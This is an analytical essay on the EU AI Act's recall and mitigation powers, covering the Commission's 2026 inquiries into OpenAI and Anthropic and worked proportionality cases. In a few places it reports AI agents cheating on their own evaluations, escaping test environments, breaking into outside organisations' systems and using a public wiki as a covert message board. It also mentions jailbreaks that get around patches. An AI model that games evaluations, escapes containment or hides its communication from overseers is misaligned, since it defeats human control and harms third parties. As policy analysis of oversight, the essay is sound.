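Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act plainly does not cover testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as put into service.

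This objection is strong for a model that engineers are still testing, but weaker for one that hundreds of employees use every day, even if the company calls it a research model. Companies often keep testing a model while employees use it in their daily work, and Article 2(8) does not list the activities it exempts.

Article 2(6) separately exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* reads this exemption narrowly, by analogy with REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. REACH treats work in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific research, and scaling up production as product research. On this reading, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a model that improves the training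 of the company's next product.

The comparison is useful but imperfect, because some scientific projects are also enormous, such as CERN's particle accelerators, and a discovery about how models learn may end up in a product years later. Still, a company would struggle to show that science was the sole purpose of a model that can write code, draft contracts and plan experiments.

The company may have a better defence if only employees in California use the model, because it has then not put the model into service in the EU. It could keep the model out of the EU by denying its Dublin office access, and would lose very little by doing so. The Act does cover foreign AI systems if people in the EU use their output, such as research results sent from California to Dublin, but that provision mentions systems and not models. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, likewise sees a good case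 for covering internal systems but concedes uncertainty about general-purpose models.

The Act probably covers a powerful model that employees in the EU use for ordinary work, but probably not a new model that a company has only tested in the United States. OpenAI's research model could be closer to either case, depending on who used it and what it was trained from.

### The incidents and the first requests

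The July incident involved two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, that were trying to cheat on their own evaluation. Stan calls it the first documented case of an autonomous agent escaping a test environment and attacking another company's working systems. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and entered the systems of three organisations.

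OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, a news site on EU affairs. That would make it more awkward for OpenAI to argue that the Act did not apply to the breach, although a company may report an incident out of caution without accepting that it had to.

It is unclear whether a second report was filed on time. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report. Cornelißen notes that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when it arrived. Providers must report serious incidents without undue delay, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. Regnier also said that a report must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

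The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described them two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Euractiv reports that if a company didn't reply, the Commission would send a second request before considering a fine.

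The Commission did not send the letters to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some. It did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among the first recipients. The questions about theft and outside evaluators also apply to models before release, so the answers could help the Office understand internal use even if the Act does not fully cover it.

On 11 September, Regnier warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases and said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. But the warning was about the Commission's powers in general. Regnier did not announce a request or claim that an unreleased model could be recalled, and the Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

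### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The European Commission convened its scientific panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which companies lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. According to Constantin, Virkkunen said in her opening remarks that the information requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The experts warned her that leading laboratories' security was inadequate and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Euronews.

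Five days later, Euronews reported the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. An unnamed Commission official told it that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of the Hugging Face breach, which had affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

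The comparison explains why the Commission wants to act, but it does not show that the Act allows it to. If a prototype car leaves a test track and hits a pedestrian, it has caused harm on a public road even though nobody has put it on sale. Similarly, a model could cause harm in the EU without being supplied there, and the Act ties a model provider's duties to supply.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a more promising theory from Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A provider that sells a model with systemic risk must assess its risks throughout its life. If the provider keeps testing the model, or a new version from the same training run, on machines with internet access, its assessment should cover what happens if the model gets out. The theory is strongest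 for a model like Sol, assuming OpenAI already supplied it in the EU, and weakest for a new research model unrelated to any commercial one.

The inquiry has not yet produced a finding. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had asked, among other things, whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU.

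Even after opening formal proceedings, the Commission would need to make a separate request under Article 93 to change how either company tests its models. It would also be difficult to impose a fine for the July breach, because the power to fine model providers began only on 2 August 2026 and the EU Charter forbids penalties that did not exist when the conduct took place. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that unsafe testing continued after that date.

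### What a measure could require

The Commission could ask a company that has not released its model to make several kinds of change. The table applies only if the Act covers the model.

| Measure | What the company would do | Basis in Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on testing | Test agents without internet access and have staff watch the riskiest runs | Good, as mitigation after an evaluation |
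| Security conditions | Protect the weights and internal passwords, and let outsiders inspect the protection | Good, as mitigation after an evaluation |
| Conditions on release | Keep the model from EU customers until it passes named tests | Fair, as a restriction |
| Permanent bar on release | Never supply the model in the EU | Weak |
| Shutdown of internal use | Switch off every running copy | Uncertain, as a recall by analogy with AI systems |
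| Deletion | Destroy the weights | None |

Security conditions and limits on testing have the best legal basis, because the Act's paragraph on mitigation does not mention the market. They also address how the research model got into Hugging Face. It had not been released, so a bar on release would not have stopped it. The disadvantage of these measures is that the Commission must evaluate the model first.

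The Commission could restrict a model before its first sale if Article 93 lets it limit future supply. The wording barely allows this reading, because "restrict the making available" could also mean limiting supply that has already begun. A permanent ban is harder to justify, because EU product law lists prohibiting supply and restricting it as separate measures, and withdrawal applies to products already in the supply chain.

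The Commission could avoid most of this argument by telling the company before the launch that it would request a withdrawal, or issue an urgent order, on launch day. Few companies would want to announce a product after such a warning. A company that counts as the provider of a model with systemic risk could instead offer a binding commitment not to release the model until outside experts had tested it.

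Using recall to shut down a model's internal use depends on treating the company as both provider and deployer. Under the Act, a company that uses an AI system under its own authority is a deployer, so it could in principle recall a system from itself by disabling it. Applying this to a model requires the same analogy from systems to models as any other model recall, and a court might hesitate to extend that analogy to a model that never left the company.

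Any of these measures would also have to apply outside the EU. If the Commission asked OpenAI to isolate only its test machines in Dublin, an AI agent being tested in California could still break into a French hospital's computers. A worldwide limit on testing is therefore more clearly connected to danger in the EU than a worldwide limit on sales. But a European regulator would still be deciding how engineers in San Francisco run their experiments, and OpenAI would certainly challenge that if the tested model had never been available in Europe.

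Compliance would be difficult to check because customers cannot see whether a company has disconnected its test machines from the internet. The AI Office would need logs, inspections and truthful information from employees. According to Mätzler, it has launched a whistleblower tool. When nobody outside the company can use a model, an engineer's report may be the first sign that the provider has not done what it promised.

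## Who bears the cost, and when a recall is proportionate

When a provider withdraws a model from the market, its customers bear much of the cost, even if they did nothing wrong, whereas a company that disconnects its test machines from the internet bears most of the cost itself. EU law requires the Commission to weigh the harm to customers before it requests a recall.

### Who loses when a model disappears

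Suppose the company that makes the hospital tool needs six weeks to test a replacement model. Until then, doctors write the discharge letters themselves, which takes 15 minutes longer per patient. A hospital that discharges 80 patients a day loses 20 hours of doctors' time daily, or 840 hours over the six weeks.

The software company could switch to another model immediately. But after the shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026, the consultancy Gartner warned companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic fallback to older models, and advised them to pause any work that could not tolerate lower quality or changed safety behaviour. A hospital supplier would probably also need the legal review that Greenberg Traurig recommended, covering promises to customers, limits on data handling and the rules of its sector.

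Few companies have much experience switching AI providers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in mid-2025. It found that three providers accounted for about three-quarters of companies' API use, and that only 11% of respondents had switched provider in the previous year. The survey is small and more than a year old, but it suggests one recall could disrupt many products whose makers have never tested an alternative.

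A recall also takes a model away from people who use it to defend against cyberattacks. In *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, Stan (2026) reported that cybersecurity leaders opposed the Fable 5 order, arguing that it disarmed defenders while a Chinese rival, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, filled the gap. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) pointed out that the same tools help attackers and defenders. But attackers can probably replace a tool faster. A criminal group can switch the same day, while a bank's security team may need months to approve a new supplier and may not be allowed to send its code to China.

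The June shutdown is weak evidence of what a typical recall would cost. Fable 5 was three days old, so most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. The public accounts also contain warnings and advice rather than measured losses. Withdrawing a model after companies have built on it for a year would almost certainly cause them greater losses.

Article 93 gives no compensation to customers that depend on the model, such as a hospital. Their contracts may exclude claims against the provider, and EU courts almost never award damages for a lawful measure. Only the provider has the right to be heard before the Commission requests a measure, so the Commission could decide without learning about these customers. It could learn about them through a reporting channel that, according to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened for downstream providers.

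### The proportionality test

Article 93 allows a request only "where necessary and appropriate". EU law adds a general duty of proportionality, which the Court of Justice set out in Fedesa (1990), a case about a ban on hormones in livestock farming. For a recall, the test has three steps:

1. Would the recall reduce the risk?
2. Would a milder measure reduce it about as well?
3. Do the benefits of the recall outweigh the harm it causes?

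*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Science, 2026) applies the same principle to the testing of models. It notes that the principle requires the regulator to calibrate its actions to their objectives, and calls for scientific methods of doing so. No such method exists yet for recalls, so the Commission would have to rely largely on judgement.

The Commission would not have to prove that a model will cause a disaster before acting against it. In Pfizer (2002), the EU's lower court upheld the withdrawal of an antibiotic from animal feed, although scientists disagreed about whether it endangered people. The court held that the EU could act before the danger was certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. A court could reasonably apply the same approach to a model. The Commission would then need real test results or incidents, but would not have to show that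 people had already died.

### Milder measures, in order

The second step requires a list of alternatives. The table runs roughly from the mildest to the strictest.

| Measure | What customers lose | When it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Little, unless a new filter also blocks harmless requests | Users keep finding ways around it |
| Extra monitoring | Some privacy, and access if the provider wrongly suspends them | The harm happens before anyone can react |
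| Removal of one capability | Products that depend on that capability | The danger comes from the model's general knowledge |
| Verified users only | Access, for anyone who cannot pass the check | Verified users cause harm, or the model causes it unprompted |
| No new customers | Nothing for existing customers | The people causing harm already have accounts |
| Timed withdrawal | The whole model for a fixed period | The provider cannot repair it in that time |

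The order can change with the facts. An existing customer might prefer a ban on newcomers to an identity check, for example.

OpenAI already uses a version of the second measure during its own work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, automated alerts go to researchers and security engineers, who pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That may be quick enough to catch someone who needs days of help with a weapon. But an agent can do a lot of damage in 30 minutes, which is presumably why OpenAI wants to automate the shutdown for severe cases.

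Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested that regulators could require a provider to remove one capability, internet access, until it fixes its safety problems. He considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools but warns that a provider can announce that it has shut down the model and is using a different one (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Commission could word a limit on what agents may do so that it also applies to the replacement.

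The first three measures look like mitigation, so the Commission would need a formal evaluation before requiring them. It probably would not need one for the last three, which limit supply. The Commission might therefore skip the milder options to avoid the extra work, but a court would ask why it had not done the evaluation. The Commission could often avoid this problem with a conditional restriction that lets the provider supply the model in the EU only with the patch installed.

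### A coding model with a flaw that can be patched

The first case is invented, with these facts:

- A model for programmers runs only on its provider's servers. In the EU, 10 million people use it and 4,000 companies have built products on it.
- Someone publishes a jailbreak that makes it write working ransomware. The provider's logs show about 200 such answers a day.
- The provider can immediately send all security-related requests to an older model. This stops 95% of the harmful answers but gives worse results for 3% of ordinary requests.
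- Within ten days, the provider can train a filter that stops 99% and blocks far fewer ordinary requests.

A withdrawal passes the first step because it would stop all 200 harmful answers a day from this model, or 2,000 over the ten days.

At the second step, the Commission has to compare withdrawal with sending security requests to the older model, not with doing nothing. Sending them there prevents 1,900 harmful answers. Withdrawal prevents only 100 more, but it leaves 10 million people without the coding model for ten days.

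The Commission could argue that the milder measure is slightly less effective, so withdrawal is necessary. Even if a court accepted this, the Commission would probably lose at the third step. Ransomware can shut down a hospital, so 100 harmful answers matter, but most would not lead to a successful attack, and some of the people asking would get help elsewhere. The Commission should request the switch to the older model now and the filter within ten days.

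A timed withdrawal may become necessary if the provider refuses to take a milder measure, since that measure then does not reduce the risk. It may also become necessary if users get around the new filter within days and the provider has no better one.

The two accounts of the Fable 5 order differ on this point. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak was narrow and that it was willing to work on it, a similar request from the Commission would probably fail the second step. If David Sacks is right that the company refused to fix the jailbreak, the Commission would have a much stronger case, but it would still have to show that the jailbreak was dangerous.

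### A biology model that no patch makes safe

The second model is also invented and runs only on its provider's servers:

- In the EU, 5 million people use it, including researchers at 150 laboratories who develop drugs and vaccines.
- In outside tests, novices with the model completed most of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus. Novices with a search engine or any other public model did not.
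- The provider has released three patches in two months. Testers got around each within a week by splitting the task into harmless-looking questions.
- Blocking biology questions does not help either, because testers get the same information by asking about chemistry and laboratory equipment.
- An older model from the same provider lacks the dangerous ability and can do most customers' ordinary work.

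The first step is easily met because novices have no equivalent model to turn to. At the second step, neither a patch nor removing one capability is an option on these facts. Monitoring is too risky because the harmless-looking questions are hard to spot and one successful attempt could be enough. Closing the model to new customers would leave 5 million people with access.

Checking users could work. The provider could verify the staff and security of the 150 laboratories, keep the model open to them, and move everyone else to the older model. That would be a recall for almost all customers, with an exemption for listed organisations. A complete recall would be harder to justify unless the laboratories could not protect their accounts or had little need for the model.

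The third step compares a certain cost with an unlikely disaster. Suppose it costs EU customers €200 million to change models. If €4 million is a reasonable amount to spend on preventing one death, the recall is worth its cost if it prevents at least 50 deaths on average. If the danger is an attack that would kill 100,000 people, the recall only has to lower the probability of that attack by 1 in 2,000.

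Nobody can measure a probability that small, and a court would not expect the Commission to. But the calculation shows how little the recall has to achieve when the possible harm is this large. With consistent test results and three failed patches, the Commission would have evidence of far more than a hypothetical risk, and the recall would probably be lawful.

The result would be less clear if the provider had published the weights, because the benefit at the first step would shrink while honest businesses would still have to change models.

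### When rival models can do the same

No other model matched the biology model, but most models soon have equals. A provider can then object that a recall would achieve nothing, much as Anthropic did over Fable 5.

The objection that people would switch to a rival model belongs at the first step of the test. If everyone who would misuse a model can move to an equally good one, a recall causes disruption and prevents no harm. If 70% of them move and the rest give up, it prevents 30% of the harm. The Commission would need evidence on how many would move, including whether the rival costs more, has better safeguards or requires expensive hardware. The objection is strongest when the rival has open weights and the likely attackers are skilled.

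The provider's comparison with other models must also cover the same danger. Two models may both find a simple flaw, while only one can turn it into an attack on a hospital. Anthropic's tests included an exploit but covered only what was in one report, so they did not show that rival models could match what Fable 5 can do on harder tasks when its safeguards are bypassed.

The usual reply is that each provider is responsible for its own risk. Article 55 requires a provider to reduce the systemic risks of its model, with no exception for risks that a competitor also creates. EU courts likewise hold that a company that breaks a rule cannot use equal treatment as a defence because others broke it too.

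This reply works better for a fine than for a recall. A fine punishes a breach of duty, which is just as serious if a rival has committed it too. A recall is supposed to reduce a danger, so the Commission has to show that the recall would reduce it.

If the Commission declined to recall a model because an equally dangerous one was on the market, each provider could point to the other and neither model would ever be recalled. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, which shows how this reasoning could weaken safeguards in practice. The Commission can avoid this by opening cases against both providers and requesting the same measure on the same day. This is feasible if both models are hosted, but not if the second model's weights are public. In that case, the Commission might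 do more good by helping hospitals fix their software.

### Whether the Commission would ever use the power

Sceptics doubt that the Commission will ever recall a leading model. They point to its small staff, Europe's dependence on American models and pressure from Washington.

Figures for the AI Office's staff vary with what people count. In June, Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). At the end of July, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Some of them may be among the 36 people Stan counted in the evaluation unit that week.

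The Office is smaller than some experts think it should be, whichever count is used. Christoph notes that the Swiss think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models alone by 2030. Funding has also been a problem. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the Office had €46.5 million, while the UK's AI Security Institute started with £100 million. At least two of the Office's staff had moved to the institute that year.

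A recall is possible even with a small staff, because other bodies can help with the testing. Cornelißen reports that by September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The staff shortage is more likely to affect what the Commission asks for. Checking a patch every few weeks takes more work than checking that a model is off, but the Commission must consider the patch first. An overstretched AI Office may therefore prefer commitments that outside experts check at the provider's expense.

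Europe's dependence on foreign models is the more serious obstacle. Most leading developers are outside Europe, as sceptical members of the European Parliament pointed out in Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). If the Commission removed a widely used American model, European companies would lose it while their American competitors kept it. In June, the Commission itself objected that the US order against Anthropic discriminated against Europeans, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

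The US government has also retaliated against people involved in EU digital rules. In December 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, it barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country. American pressure has not stopped enforcement, since the Commission still fined Google and ordered Meta to open WhatsApp in 2026, but neither decision took a popular product away from Europeans. The pressure may ease because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the Financial Times' report on what Brussels hopes to gain from this.

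The opposing argument is that the Commission can get results without using the power. It only had to threaten TikTok to make the company give up its rewards programme. Christoph adds that the first DSA cases led to no fines in their first year but still made platforms take the rules more seriously.

A threat does not need to be very credible to work. In the earlier example, a six-month withdrawal from the EU would cost the provider €600 million, as much as the maximum fine for refusing. If better safeguards would cost €20 million, the provider should accept them if it thinks the chance of losing the €600 million is above 1 in 30.

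A provider may think the chance of a recall is close to zero, especially if half of Europe's hospitals use its model. It may also promise safeguards and deliver little if it expects the AI Office to be too busy to check. The Commission has not announced any binding commitment under Article 93, so there is no direct evidence yet that the threat of a recall works for models.

The sceptics are probably right about a complete recall of a leading model that has been on the market for a year. They are less convincing about smaller measures, which burden Europeans less. The Commission could credibly threaten to limit one dangerous capability, or to stop a new model in its first week, when few companies have built on it. The Commission therefore has its best chance to use the power soon after a model's release, when it also knows least about the danger.

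Enforcement will also depend on political support. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Soares that the Commission must give the Office the backing, resources and expertise to act immediately. Uuk reports that Pour Demain and two other organisations, in an open letter to EU leaders, asked the Commission to follow its information requests with the "full escalation ladder", up to fines and removing models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what providers report about their own models. Without that ability, the Commission might not know when a recall was needed.

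### Notice periods, fallback duties and published criteria

The Commission could make a recall less harmful by giving customers notice. If the hospital's supplier had 30 days' warning of the withdrawal, doctors would write letters by hand for 12 days instead of 42, and the hospital would lose 240 hours instead of 840. A recall that causes less harm is easier to justify at the third step.

A notice period also keeps a dangerous model running and gives attackers a reason to act before it ends. The Commission could avoid most of that by setting different dates for different users. For the biology model, the provider could cut off anonymous users immediately and give identified businesses a month to move, while monitoring them closely and limiting their use of the model to their existing products. There should be no such grace period for an agent that breaks into other companies' computers unprompted.

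A fallback duty would require companies to prepare before anything goes wrong. Financial companies have had one since January 2025, when the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act began requiring them to have exit strategies for outside IT services that support critical or important functions. EU cybersecurity law requires hospitals to plan for disruption but does not specifically require a tested substitute for an AI model. Lawmakers could add that requirement for tools whose failure would endanger patients. For everyone else, Cornelißen's advice is probably enough. He suggests that developers build software that lets them change models through a setting, and that project managers list a model's availability in the EU as a separate risk.

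An older model from the same provider may be the quickest replacement, but the provider might have to withdraw it too if it has the same flaw. Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A company therefore has to test the substitute on its own work, and repeat the tests when either model changes. This testing could be expensive for a small supplier, so a duty to do it for every product would be hard to defend.

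Publishing criteria would be the least burdensome option. The Commission could issue guidelines on what evidence it needs for a recall, which milder measures it considers first, and what a provider must show to bring a model back. This would not need new legislation. In its statement on the June order, even Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

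Guidelines would also make the threat of a recall more believable, because a provider could see how close it was to one. EU courts generally hold the Commission to its own guidelines unless it gives good reasons for departing from them. The Commission might dislike being bound in this way, and a precise threshold would encourage providers to stay just below it. The Commission could instead publish the kinds of evidence it would consider and the order in which it would consider measures, without setting a threshold score, and illustrate them with worked cases like the two above.
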